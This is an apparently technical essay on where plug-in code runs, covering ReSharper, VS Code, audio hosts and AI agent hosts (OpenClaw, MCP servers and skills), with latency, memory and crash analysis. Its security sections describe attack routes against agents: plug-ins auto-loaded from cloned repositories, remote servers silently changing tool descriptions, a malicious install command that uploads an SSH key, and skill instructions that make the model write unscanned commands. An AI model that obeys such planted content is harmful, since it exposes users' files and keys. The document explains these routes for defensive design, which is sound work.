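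After ReSharper moved out of Visual Studio's process, the median delay in the most realistic of six typing tests fell from 26.4 to 16.7 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile fell from 316 to 41, according to JetBrains' *ReSharper’s Out-of-Process Journey* (2025). JetBrains' *ReSharper’s New Out-of-Process Engine Cuts Visual Studio startup UI freezes by 61%* (2025) reports that the total time the editor was frozen during startup, with a solution of about 223 projects, fell from 26 seconds to 10.1. Visual Studio froze for 6.3 seconds without any extension, so ReSharper's own contribution seems to have dropped from about 20 seconds to about 4. The startup test compared two versions of ReSharper, so some of the gain may have come from other improvements.

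ReSharper began running in a separate process by default in July 2026, seven years after the 2019 update, according to JetBrains' *ReSharper 2026.2* (2026). Some debugger features and dependency diagrams still did not work in the separate process, and users who need them can switch back. ReSharper also stays in-process by default for anyone who has installed dotCover, a JetBrains tool that shows which code a program's tests have run.

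ReSharper stayed inside Visual Studio for so long because it had a wide interface, meaning that it used many of the host's functions and objects in many different ways. Message delay can't have been the obstacle, because ReSharper became more responsive after it moved to a separate process. A stub can turn a function call into a message automatically, but someone still has to decide what to send in place of a live object and what the user should see before the answer arrives. For a wide interface, this means redesigning hundreds of interactions. An agent plug-in that takes a place name and returns a line of text needs very little redesign, unlike one that hooks into the agent host's live objects.

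### One process for all the extensions

Visual Studio Code avoided this problem by keeping the interface between the editor and its extensions narrow. According to Microsoft's *Extension Host*, running extensions in a separate host stops them from slowing the editor's startup or its response to the user, and from modifying its user interface. An extension can't rebuild the editor's window as an in-process Visual Studio extension can. Microsoft's *Extensibility Principles and Patterns* conceded that developers might find the approach restrictive at first.

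Visual Studio Code and its extensions only exchange messages, so they can run on different computers. When a developer works on files on a remote machine, the editor starts another extension host there, and extensions that need the files normally run in it. Extensions that need the user's screen or devices run locally.

The extensions in one host share a process, however. If one extension crashes that process, the editor keeps running but the other extensions in the host stop. A long calculation in one extension can also delay the others. Extensions have the same permissions as the editor, so running them in a separate process does little to protect against a malicious one.

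Microsoft relies mostly on checks outside the process to protect users from malicious extensions. Visual Studio Code asks users to confirm that they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. The Visual Studio Marketplace scans every new extension and update for malware, and tests how extensions behave in a sandboxed virtual machine. If Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, the editor uninstalls it automatically. Such checks can fail, as Google's did with the altered Cyberhaven update.

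### Audio plug-ins and the 1.3-millisecond deadline

In music software, the time it takes to pass messages between processes can be reason enough to load plug-ins in-process. Programs for recording and mixing music load third-party plug-ins such as equalisers and compressors. The central part of their interface is narrow, with the host giving the plug-in a short block of sound and the plug-in returning a processed block. But the host has to do this many times a second, and it can't be late.

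The developers of Ardour, an open-source audio program, keep plug-ins in-process and have published the calculations behind that choice. Digital audio commonly uses 48,000 samples, or measurements of the sound, per second. If the host processes 64 samples at a time, it has 1.3 milliseconds to finish each block. If it takes longer, the listener hears a click or a gap.

Ardour's example is a session with 128 tracks and three plug-ins on each, or 384 in total. If every plug-in runs outside the host, the processor must switch from the host to each plug-in and back, which makes 768 switches per block. At Ardour's assumed average of 30 microseconds per switch, these take 23 milliseconds. If the host can hand over all the plug-ins on a track together, it needs only 256 switches, but these still take 7.7 milliseconds, about six times the time available.

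The 30 microseconds is a rough figure, and Ardour gives a realistic range of 10 to 300. Even at 10 microseconds, the faster arrangement would take about 2.6 milliseconds. The calculation adds up the switches as if one processor core performed them all, but several cores can work on independent tracks at once, so the real limit is probably less strict than Ardour suggests.

A host can also gain time by processing larger blocks. Ardour estimates that its example would need blocks of about 700 to 2,000 samples, adding a delay of roughly 14 to 40 milliseconds. A musician playing a keyboard through the software may notice that delay, since Ardour considers low latency to be about 5 milliseconds between pressing a key and hearing the note. A small session with twelve separately hosted plug-ins would need only 24 switches, which would take about 0.7 milliseconds on Ardour's assumption and leave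 almost half of the original 1.3 milliseconds for processing sound. Ardour advises people whose plug-ins crash to stop using them or choose another host.

Bitwig Studio, a commercial audio program, lets the user decide. Bitwig's *Plug-in Handling and Options* describes five settings:

| Setting | Where plug-ins run | What a crash can take down |
|---|---|---|
| Within Bitwig | With the program's audio engine | The audio engine |
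| Together | All in one separate process | All plug-ins |
| By manufacturer | One process per manufacturer | That manufacturer's plug-ins |
| By plug-in | One process for all copies of a plug-in | Copies of that plug-in |
| Individually | One process per copy | That copy only |

The settings near the top of the table can use less memory, and those near the bottom are safer. Grouping by manufacturer is useful because some companies design their plug-ins to communicate with one another. Under any general setting, the user can choose particular plug-ins to run individually, so a musician can isolate one that often crashes without giving every other plug-in in the session its own process. According to Sound on Sound, REAPER, another audio program, has a similar menu for each plug-in, with choices that include a separate process, a dedicated process and "native only", in which plug-ins share memory.

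When a plug-in crashes in Bitwig, a notice replaces its controls, and the user can reload the plug-in with a click, often while the music keeps playing. Bitwig's manual calls the separate processes "sandboxes", but it describes only protection against crashes and mentions no limits on the files or network connections a plug-in can use.

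## Where does an AI agent's plug-in code run?

Plug-ins for AI agents run in four main places, and one agent often uses several of them at once.

| Placement | Where the code runs | What it can reach without a sandbox | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function in the host's process | The host's own memory | Everything the host can reach | A native OpenClaw plug-in |
| Child process over stdio | A separate process on the same machine | The user's files and network | A local MCP server in Cursor, a code editor |
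| Remote server over HTTP | Usually another organisation's machine | The data the host sends | Supabase's MCP server |
| Instructions with scripts | Processes that the agent's shell starts | Whatever the agent's own commands can reach | An OpenClaw skill |

### Plug-ins inside OpenClaw's Gateway

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its central program, the Gateway, connects language models to tools and messaging services. OpenClaw calls the plug-ins that load into this program "native", although their authors write them in JavaScript or TypeScript and not, like Flash, as compiled code. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* describes how they get there:

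1. OpenClaw finds the plug-in and reads its manifest, a file that describes it, without running any of its code.
2. OpenClaw decides whether the plug-in is enabled, disabled or blocked. Some roles, such as the agent's memory, have room for only one plug-in at a time.
3. The Gateway loads the plug-in's code into its own process and calls the plug-in's `register` function. The plug-in uses this call to add entries to a central registry.
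4. The rest of OpenClaw looks in the registry to find out what the plug-ins offer.

A weather plug-in might register a single tool, get_weather. Other plug-ins are much more deeply integrated with the host. Some register message channels, such as Matrix or Microsoft Teams, through which users talk to the agent. Others register web routes, which are addresses where the Gateway answers HTTP requests, or hooks, which are functions the Gateway calls at set points in its work. A plug-in can even provide the connection to the language model. The OpenAI plug-in supplies text, speech and image generation.

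These plug-ins can also delay the Gateway's other work. A plug-in's start-up code and its `register` function run without interruption, so the Gateway can answer other requests only between plug-ins. OpenClaw asks plug-in authors to postpone slow work. Visual Studio's developers faced the same problem with extensions that ran on the thread that draws the window.

Developers who build their own agents can also run tools in-process without a plug-in system. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, a developer can mark an ordinary Python function as a tool. The library makes the function available through an MCP server that runs inside the developer's own program, so a tool that uses MCP does not always run in a separate process.

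### What OpenClaw means by a trusted plug-in

In March 2026 OpenClaw published a security advisory about a helper function that lets plug-ins run operating-system commands. A user had reported it as a possible vulnerability. According to OSV's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), plug-ins already had the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw, so the helper did not let them cross any sandbox boundary. For example, a plug-in could delete the user's files without using the helper.

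The advisory rated the issue medium severity and told users to install only plug-ins they trust. It also recommended using the `plugins.allow` setting to list the plug-ins OpenClaw may load. OpenClaw changed its security policy to state that such helpers are a convenience, not a sandbox. None of these remedies limits what a plug-in can do once installed.

The policy places plug-ins in OpenClaw's "trusted computing base", meaning the parts of a system that its security depends on. OpenClaw expects plug-ins to read files and environment variables and to run commands, so it does not treat these abilities as vulnerabilities. A valid report has to show that someone bypassed a boundary, for example by loading a plug-in without authorisation.

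A second advisory, published ten days after the first, described such a case. OpenClaw automatically loaded plug-ins from a folder inside whichever directory the user started it in, according to GitLab's *Workspace plugin auto-discovery allowed code execution from cloned repositories* (2026). An attacker could put a plug-in in a public code repository, and it would run when someone downloaded the repository and started OpenClaw there. The plug-in would have had no more power than any other, but the user had never agreed to install it.

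OpenClaw also has a library for safe file operations that blocks writes outside a plug-in's workspace. It helps careful authors avoid mistakes, but a malicious author can ignore it. OpenClaw states that the library "is not a sandbox", and that a plug-in with permission to run shell commands can still do anything those commands can. In-process code doesn't always need this much trust. For example, IronClaw, another agent host, runs tools as WebAssembly.

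### A session with an MCP server over stdio

Suppose a user has added a weather server to an agent host such as Cursor. The host runs a command from its settings to start the server as a child process. It then writes to the server's standard input and reads from the server's standard output.

Each message is one line of JSON, a text format for structured data, and follows JSON-RPC, a convention for remote procedure calls. According to the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the server must not write anything else to standard output, so a stray print statement breaks the protocol. The server can write log messages to standard error instead.

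In earlier versions of MCP, the host and the server had to complete an initialisation step before normal work began. The host sent an `initialize` request, and the two agreed on a protocol version and a set of features. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, removed this step, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. Every request now carries the protocol version and the host's capabilities, so the server can handle it without any earlier message.

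A host can send a `server/discover` request to learn about a server first. The reply lists the protocol versions and kinds of features the server supports, and can include advice for the language model on how to use them, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026). Hosts that also support older servers should send this request before any other. If an older server responds with an unfamiliar error or not at all, the host falls back to `initialize`. MCP's official TypeScript library starts a second, short-lived copy of the server just to make this check, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

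The host then sends a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema that specifies its arguments. The schema for `get_weather` requires one text argument, `location`. The reply also specifies how long the host may keep the list before requesting it again, which is five minutes in the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The host adds the tool descriptions to the context, and the model can now request `get_weather`.

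When the model looks up the weather in San Francisco, the host sends the server the request below, which would be on a single line in practice.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "get_weather",
   "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
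```

The server looks up the weather and replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

All messages from the server share one channel, so the host uses the `id` to match each reply to its request. The host then adds the result's text to the model's context. If a tool call fails because of a mistake in the arguments, such as a departure date in the past, the server sets `isError` to true and explains the problem in the text. The host should pass this explanation to the model, which can correct the call and try again.

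The server cannot initiate requests to the host. If it needs something during a call, such as the user's GitHub username, it returns a result marked `input_required` that contains the question. The host gets the answer from the user and resends the original call with the answer attached.

To end the session, the host closes the server's standard input and waits for the process to exit. If the server doesn't exit within a reasonable time, the host forces it to stop. The host should not shut the server down at the end of every conversation, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). One server process can handle several conversations, and the server must not assume that two requests belong together just because they came through the same channel.

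### What MCP asks of hosts

Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation and sends each server only the information that server needs, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The weather server in the example received the name of a city but none of the user's earlier messages.

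This principle covers what the host sends, but a local server can also read data the host didn't send. It normally runs with the same privileges as the host, so if the host saves its conversations in a file, the server can probably open that file. Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends, but does not require, that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network.

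The guidance is stricter about consent to installation. Some hosts let users add a local server with one click, which runs a command on their computer. Before running it, the host must show the user the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. The command itself may be malicious. One example in the guidance starts a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, which can give an attacker access to other computers. Visual Studio Code and Cursor both have consent dialogs, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*.

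The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not strictly require hosts to get a user's consent for each tool call. According to its overview, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the word "must" is binding in the specification only when it is in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The page on tools uses a capitalised "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation, for keeping a person in the loop who can refuse a call. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. A host that let the model call every tool without asking the user would send servers the same messages as a host that asked.

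### Remote servers

An MCP server can also communicate over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It then runs as an independent process that can serve many hosts. The host sends each request separately to the server's web address (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). The body of a tool call is the same JSON as over stdio. The host also copies the method and the tool's name into the headers, so network equipment can direct the request without reading the body.

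The changes of July 2026 mainly help companies that run such servers. Previously, a server could keep a session with each host, and later requests then had to reach a machine with access to that session. Now any copy of the server can answer any request, and a company can add machines as traffic grows. Model Context Protocol (2026) published comments from several server operators, including the database host Supabase and the design company Figma. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, reported that agents now make nearly 20 percent of its monthly interactive queries.

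A server on another organisation's machine cannot open the user's files or read the host's memory. It receives only what the host sends, but the model's output determines much of that. If a user asks the agent to translate a contract with a remote tool, the model has to put the contract's text into the tool's arguments, and the server's operator then has a copy. The specification therefore recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before sending them. HTTP alone doesn't keep a server away from local files, because a user can also run an HTTP server on their own machine, where it has the same access as other local programs.

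The operator of a remote server also decides when its code and tool descriptions change. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that a malicious operator can change the descriptions at any time, without any action from the user. A local server's developer has to publish a new version of the package and wait for the user to install it, which gives the user a chance to inspect the change. The attacker who altered Cyberhaven's browser extension had to get the new version through Google's review, but a remote server's operator can change the server without submitting the new version to a store.

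### Skills and the agent's shell

When a skill includes scripts, the host adds the skill's instructions to the context but does not load the scripts into its memory or connect to them as a server. For example, a weather skill's instructions might include a command that runs a script called `forecast.py` with the name of a place. When a user asks about the weather, the model calls the agent's shell tool with that command. The host starts the script as a new process and adds the script's output to the context.

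In OpenClaw, a skill's code runs with the agent's permissions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*. The shell's settings determine which machine the code runs on. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. When it is off, commands run on the same machine as the Gateway and can open the same files as the Gateway.

Before loading a skill, OpenClaw scans its code line by line for dangerous patterns, such as code that starts other programs, or that reads environment variables and also uses the network. But a skill doesn't need to include code. Its instructions can tell the model to write a command itself, and the scanner can't check that command because it doesn't exist when the skill's files are scanned.

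### Why authors choose one placement over another

A plug-in that only gives the agent a new tool can use any of the four placements, but one that changes how the agent itself works usually needs to run in-process. For example, a plug-in that connects the agent to a new messaging service has to act when a user's message arrives, before the model has called any tool. OpenClaw gives in-process plug-ins hooks and message channels for this, whereas an MCP server mostly waits for the host to call it.

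In July 2026, MCP narrowed this interface further by deprecating sampling, a feature that lets servers ask the host's language model to generate text. Under MCP's guidance, new servers should contact a model provider directly, so their developers need their own account and key. An OpenClaw plug-in can still get text from a model by calling a function in the Gateway, `api.runtime.llm.complete`.

Shared state is another reason to run in-process. When OpenClaw creates a plug-in's tools for a new turn of the conversation, it passes that turn's details to the plug-in, and the tools keep the turn's permissions, memory and sandbox settings. A server that handles many conversations has no such connection to any of them. To keep track of a shopping basket between calls, it returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to include in later calls. This fails if the model copies the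 identifier incorrectly or the identifier is no longer in the context.

The advantages of a separate process are mainly practical, including a wider choice of programming language. Native OpenClaw plug-ins have to be in JavaScript or TypeScript because they run inside a program that uses those languages. An MCP server runs in its own process, so it can use any language that can read and write lines of text. The MCP project released updated libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# with the July version, and a test version for Rust.

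A separate process also lets developers update a plug-in without matching every change in the host. OpenClaw warns outside developers that many of its newer plug-in functions may still change, and describes its older hooks as the safest choice for compatibility. MCP's maintainers promise to keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months. Hosts and servers can also support several protocol versions at once and use one they share. Remote servers make updates easier still, because the operator can fix a bug for every user at once.

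An author can also write one MCP server and offer it to users of many hosts. MCP's designers took this idea partly from the Language Server Protocol, which lets code editors share support for programming languages. An OpenClaw plug-in that registers the same weather tool works only in OpenClaw, so its author would have to write another version for each other host with its own plug-in system.

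## How much time and memory does a process boundary cost an agent?

Ardour's developers load audio plug-ins in-process because the host has 1.3 milliseconds to finish each block of sound. An agent rarely has a deadline like that. It waits for a language model before each tool call, usually for seconds, so a delay that would ruin a recording may make no noticeable difference. The time an agent's session takes can be written as a sum:

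*T* = *kS* + *nc* + *W* + *mL*

- *k* is the number of plug-in servers the host starts, and *S* is the average start-up time, from the host's command until the server is ready to answer.
- *n* is the number of tool calls, and *c* is the per-call overhead, meaning the time spent getting the request to the other process and the reply back.
- *W* is the tools' own work, such as reading a file or waiting for a weather service.
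- *m* is the number of model steps, and *L* is the time from sending the model its context to receiving its response.

Moving a plug-in into or out of the host's process changes *kS* and *nc* but leaves *W* and *mL* much the same. The sum applies when everything happens in sequence, but a host that starts its servers in parallel waits only for the slowest one.

### Starting a server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) timed the start-up of five MCP servers, first as ordinary processes and then in containers that restricted what the servers could access. The tests ran on a MacBook and a Debian Linux virtual machine. The times below are averages of five runs, in milliseconds.

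| Server | macOS, plain process | macOS, container | Debian, plain process | Debian, container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key demonstration | 157 | 359 | 176 | 608 |
| Google Maps | 79 | 237 | 76 | 395 |
| Weather | 554 | 643 | 620 | 857 |
| Time | 342 | 502 | 495 | 676 |
| WeChat | 567 | 888 | 679 | 955 |

The container added 89 to 433 milliseconds to start-up. Once the servers were running, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian. The operations were reading an environment variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching a web page.

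These results show how much time a container adds compared with a plain process. Every server in the table already ran outside the host, so the comparison can't show how much time in-process loading would save. The plain-process columns do give realistic values for *S*, averaging about 0.3 seconds on the Mac and 0.4 on Debian. Bühler and colleagues excluded the time to download a server's package, which a user may also have to wait for on the first run.

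Creating the process accounts for very little of this time. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) reports 539 microseconds for creating a bare sandbox in its own process. Most of the rest goes to starting a language runtime and loading libraries. In *From Translation to Superset* (2026), a Python agent program took 53.9 milliseconds just to load its main entry point. A plug-in inside a Python host can use the host's runtime, but it still has to load any libraries the host hasn't loaded. Attributing all of *S* to the boundary therefore overstates the boundary's overhead.

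### The same call with and without a boundary

*MCP vs Direct vs CLI Benchmark*, by the GitHub user odedha-dr, makes the comparison that the container study leaves out. An agent had to list a directory, read a file and write a summary. It used the same three tools in each test, first as Python functions in its own process, then through an MCP server over stdio, and then as scripts that each started a new process.

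| Measurement | In-process | MCP server over stdio | New process per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tool call, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.8 ms | 4.6 ms | 28.8 ms |
| Average tool call, GPT-4o | 2.8 ms | 3.3 ms | 26.9 ms |
| Whole task, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.8 s | 10.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Whole task, GPT-4o | 3.8 s | 3.6 s | 3.6 s |

The MCP server added 0.5 milliseconds per call in one comparison and 2.8 in the other. The whole task still finished slightly sooner with MCP in both, presumably because the models' response times varied by far more than a few milliseconds. The averages are rough because each comes from two runs of three calls. Even the average time for the same in-process functions differed by a millisecond between the two models.

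A tool that only returns its input gives a firmer limit on how much time in-process loading can save, because almost all the time such an "echo" call takes is overhead. cMCP's *Performance baselines*, published by the developers of an MCP library written in C, used one client to call echo tools on three servers over stdio. After 1,000 warm-up calls, the median call took 20 microseconds with a server in C, 89 with one in JavaScript and 954 with one in Python. Only the servers differed, so the differences in time came from their languages and libraries. Replacing the Python server with the C one would remove 98 percent of the overhead while keeping the server in a separate process.

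These are single-run figures from one desktop computer, and the project has an interest in showing that C is fast. But *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) also reports a very short time, a median of 0.01 milliseconds for a minimal echo server over stdio. HTTP between two programs on the same machine took 0.39 milliseconds. The paper estimates, but did not measure, about 30 milliseconds for a remote server in the same cloud region, nearly all of it network time.

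*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) reports that a simple call to another process, using a standard method of waiting for the reply, takes more than 300 times as long as an ordinary function call. This matters when a browser decodes an image, because it may switch between its own code and the decoder very often. But an ordinary function call takes only a few nanoseconds, so one that takes 300 times as long still finishes in about a microsecond.

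The choice of language matters even more on a busy server. According to the MCP Java SDK's *Java Leads MCP Server Performance Benchmarks with Sub-Millisecond Latency*, TM Dev Lab tested servers in four languages, each with one processor core and 50 simulated users at a time. Average response times were 0.835 milliseconds for Java, 0.855 for Go, 10.66 for JavaScript on Node.js and 26.45 for Python. These times include the tools' own work, such as calculating Fibonacci numbers, and probably a lot of queueing for the single core. An agent with a local server to itself wouldn't queue, which may be why Python took under a millisecond in cMCP's echo test. Still, the gap between Java and Python is over a thousand times as long as a complete call to the C server, which took 20 microseconds.

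*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) timed a useful task, copying a file through a real MCP server. The copy needed two calls, one to read and one to write, and took a median of 2.28 milliseconds. A controller that checked permissions and kept records added 0.26 milliseconds in one series of tests and 0.31 in another. A different security system, which did its analysis inside the server, added more than 7 milliseconds. As in the container study, even the fastest version crossed a process boundary, so these increases measure the time added by the security checks. Launching the server took 0.68 seconds, about as long as 300 copies.

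### Eight servers and forty calls

Suppose a user asks an agent for a report, and the agent has eight plug-in servers and makes forty tool calls. Assume each server takes 0.4 seconds to start, each model step takes 5 seconds, and each call adds 3 milliseconds of overhead, slightly more than the larger difference odedha-dr found. For model steps, Liu measured a median of 4.6 seconds per request for a GPT model, and *ActPlane* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 10 seconds. If the model requests one call at a time and then writes its answer, it needs 41 steps.

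Start-up takes 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 seconds, the calls add 40 × 0.003 = 0.12 seconds, and the model takes 41 × 5 = 205 seconds. The process boundary therefore accounts for at most 3.32 of 208.32 seconds, or 1.6 percent, and almost all of that is start-up. The overhead on the forty calls is about 0.06 percent of the session, too little for any user to notice.

This calculation overstates the boundary's share because it leaves out *W*, the time taken by the tools' own work, which can be long. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same coding tasks and found that waiting for the model took about 47 to 78 percent of the time and running tools took about 22 to 43 percent.

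The result changes if the host restarts the servers for every task. Suppose the same forty calls come from forty separate requests, such as "What's the weather in San Francisco?", each needing one call and two model steps.

| Arrangement | Start-up | Call overhead | Model time | Boundary's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, servers started once | 3.2 s | 0.12 s | 205 s | 1.6% |
| The same, with containers on Debian | 5.6 s | 0.13 s | 205 s | 2.7% |
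| Forty tasks, servers kept running | 3.2 s | 0.12 s | 400 s | 0.8% |
| Forty tasks, all eight servers restarted for each | 128 s | 0.12 s | 400 s | 24% |
| Forty tasks, only the needed server restarted | 16 s | 0.12 s | 400 s | 3.9% |

Restarting every server for each weather question increases the response time from about 10 seconds to 13, which a user would notice. The simplest remedy is to keep the servers running, as recommended in MCP's guidance for hosts. If the host needs a fresh server for each task, it can start only the one the model calls. Loading plug-ins into the host's process would also reduce the delay, but it would remove the protection of a separate process, and changing when servers start can mostly solve the problem without that loss.

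Faster models would increase the boundary's share of the session time. At half a second per step, the one-task session would take about 24 seconds, and the boundary would account for up to 14 percent of it. Nearly all of that would still be start-up, while the overhead on calls would be about 0.5 percent. For an agent that waits for the model between calls, speed isn't a good reason to load plug-ins in-process now, and it probably won't be with much faster models either.

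### Memory, restarts and repeated launches

Memory use is a more serious problem when one machine runs many agents. Each separate server normally has its own copy of a language runtime. The Python program in *From Translation to Superset* used 30.3 megabytes, compared with 10 to 15 for a typical compiled Rust program. Eight Python servers of that size would use about 240 megabytes, which is manageable on a laptop. A hundred agents with eight servers each would use about 24 gigabytes before the tools did any work.

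Some servers use much more memory. In *Isabelle Pool Server*, Ren and Li (2026) studied agents that use Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The October 2026 version of one MCP server they tested required a separate process for each independent agent. Each session used 2.6 to 3.6 gigabytes, partly because each process had its own Java runtime. With the largest of three proof libraries, 32 agents used 114 of the machine's 128 gigabytes. Ren and Li's own server keeps a pool of sessions behind one shared Java process, which reduced memory use to between 0.9 and 1.3 gigabytes per session, plus about 4 gigabytes for the shared part. An agent needed 2 milliseconds to take over a running session, whereas starting a new one took 2 to 6 seconds.

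Developers who train models to use tools have the same problem, because they run many practice tasks at once and each needs a clean starting point. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) let tasks share server processes while keeping each task's database and files separate. They found that this reduced memory use, data transfer and start-up delays when many tasks ran at once.

Sharing a process between sessions saves memory but leaves them less separated. If Ren and Li's shared Java process crashed, every session would end at once, much as a crash in Visual Studio Code's extension host stops all the extensions in it. In-process loading would also put the host at risk, so it is a poor way to save memory when the agents can share a server instead.

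Security can also be a reason to restart a tool often. A malicious tool that keeps running could store a salary sheet from one call and send it out during a later one. Starting a new process for every call clears the tool's memory. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the start-up time by loading the tool once, without user data, and copying that process for each call. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and starting a new process each time was 2 to 28 times slower.

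Some agent frameworks launch many processes for each tool call, even without a security reason. In Hong's tests, MetaGPT launched a median of 117 programs per tool call, while CAMEL launched 3 on the same tasks. The median `python` command took 40.7 milliseconds, and the median `grep`, which searches text, took 2.9. MetaGPT also used about three quarters of its processor time inside the operating system's kernel, which creates processes. Launching fewer programs would speed up such an agent more than replacing one long-running server's pipe with a function call.

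### Large files and frequent hooks

MCP messages are JSON text, so a server that returns an image has to encode it as text, which usually turns every three bytes into four characters. A 30-megabyte photograph becomes a 40-megabyte message that one process has to write and the other has to read and decode. An in-process plug-in can pass the photograph's memory address instead.

If the model needs the photograph as input, the host may have to encode it anyway to send it to the model's provider. Encoding is avoidable when one plug-in crops the image, another resizes it, and the model doesn't need the cropped version. Two servers on the same machine can exchange a file name instead of the image. This saves time, but the sandbox has to let both servers open that file, which gives them slightly wider access.

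Hooks can add a lot of time because they can run so often. If a hook runs before and after every tool call in the forty-call session, and the host starts a new Python process each time, the 80 runs take 2.3 seconds at 28.8 milliseconds each, which is tolerable. But suppose the hook checks each piece of text as the model produces it, and each of the 41 steps produces 500 pieces. The hook then runs 20,500 times and takes almost ten minutes, nearly three times as long as the model takes. A Python server that stays running reduces the overhead to about 20 seconds, and the C server reduces it to under half a second.

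The host can reduce this further by sending the text in larger batches, unless the hook has to approve each piece before the user sees it. Such a hook comes closest to Ardour's situation, because it has to finish before the next piece arrives. Even then, a fast server that stays running may be quick enough.

### Programs that call tools without waiting for the model

The forty-call example depends on the model taking seconds between calls. In some agents, the model instead writes a program that calls the tools, and the host runs it in a sandbox. The program can make any number of calls before the model takes another step. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares this approach with ordinary tool calls across 14 models and notes that ordinary calls are still the main method in deployed agents.

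At 3 milliseconds per call, the overhead of about 1,700 calls adds up to the length of one 5-second model step. At the Python echo server's 954 microseconds, that takes about 5,200 calls, and at the C server's 20 microseconds, 250,000. If a program checks 10,000 records one at a time, the overhead is 9.5 seconds with the Python server and 0.2 seconds with the C server, while starting a new process for every record would take nearly five minutes.

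The sandbox adds its own delays. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes a system in which each tool call goes from the sandbox to the host and then on to an MCP server, so it crosses two boundaries. One version of the sandbox takes about 2 seconds to start and then stays ready. The other runs Python inside WebAssembly and takes about 0.7 seconds to start every time the model submits a program.

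In Red Hat's main test, the agent made 15 tool calls with the new method, far fewer than thousands, compared with 10 by ordinary tool calling. It also needed 25 turns instead of 21. The benefit was a smaller context. Descriptions of 38 tools had taken up about 15,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) on every turn, while the single tool that runs programs needed only about 220. This reduction doesn't depend on process boundaries, because an in-process tool with an equally long description would use just as many tokens.

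If the tool accepts a list, a program that needs 10,000 results can send all the records in one message and incur the overhead only once, much as JetBrains sent ReSharper's project information in bulk. If each call contacts a weather service over the internet, the network delay will be far longer than the time spent crossing between local processes.

In-process loading is therefore worth considering for speed when a program makes thousands of very short calls that each depend on the previous result, as when it steps through a simulation. But a server that keeps the simulation in memory could avoid most of the messages by accepting an instruction such as "run until the temperature reaches 30 degrees" and performing all the steps itself.

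## What happens to an agent when a plug-in crashes or hangs?

Running a plug-in in a separate process adds little delay and can keep the agent running when the plug-in fails. The benefit is smaller for failures that ordinary error handling can deal with in-process.

### Failures inside the host's process

Suppose get_weather runs inside a host written in JavaScript, such as OpenClaw's Gateway, that is handling several people's conversations. The weather service sends an empty reply, and the plug-in throws an exception, which is an error that interrupts a function and passes to the code that called it. The host can catch the exception and give the model an error message as the tool result, while the other conversations continue.

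This works only if the host is waiting for the plug-in's function when the error occurs. The plug-in might also keep a connection open to receive storm warnings. If that connection fails ten minutes later, the error happens outside any call the host made. Node.js, which runs the Gateway, exits by default when no code handles an error. OpenClaw therefore tells plug-in authors to handle asynchronous errors from their own clients and sockets. A host can install a handler for all otherwise unhandled errors, but it then keeps running with no record of what the plug-in left unfinished.

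Error handling doesn't help when a plug-in crashes in native code, runs out of memory or never returns. A JavaScript plug-in may use a compiled library to draw weather maps, and an invalid memory access in that library crashes the whole Gateway. If the plug-in keeps every map it draws, it can fill the heap, the memory that holds all the process's JavaScript objects, and the process then shuts down.

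If a plug-in enters an endless loop, the Gateway process keeps running but can't answer anyone, because it does most of its work on one thread and the plug-in is occupying that thread. A time limit inside the Gateway wouldn't help, because the code that enforces it would have to wait for the same thread.

### How OpenClaw crashed in 2026

Trilogy AI's *When Your AI Tools (OpenClaw) Keep Crashing* (2026) describes a day in April when one user's Gateway crashed more than 15 times, every 10 to 60 minutes. One cause was a bug in OpenClaw's tool for running commands. If a command kept running in the background after the agent had finished its turn and then produced more output, the Gateway's code for receiving that output raised an unhandled error, and the Gateway exited. Running the command in a separate process didn't prevent the crash because the bug was in the host's code.

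On another occasion the Gateway filled its 4-gigabyte heap after more than two hours of browser automation. The user doubled the limit, turned off 128 scheduled jobs and set the computer to restart the Gateway automatically. The bug in the command tool still caused occasional crashes, but the Gateway was running again within five seconds.

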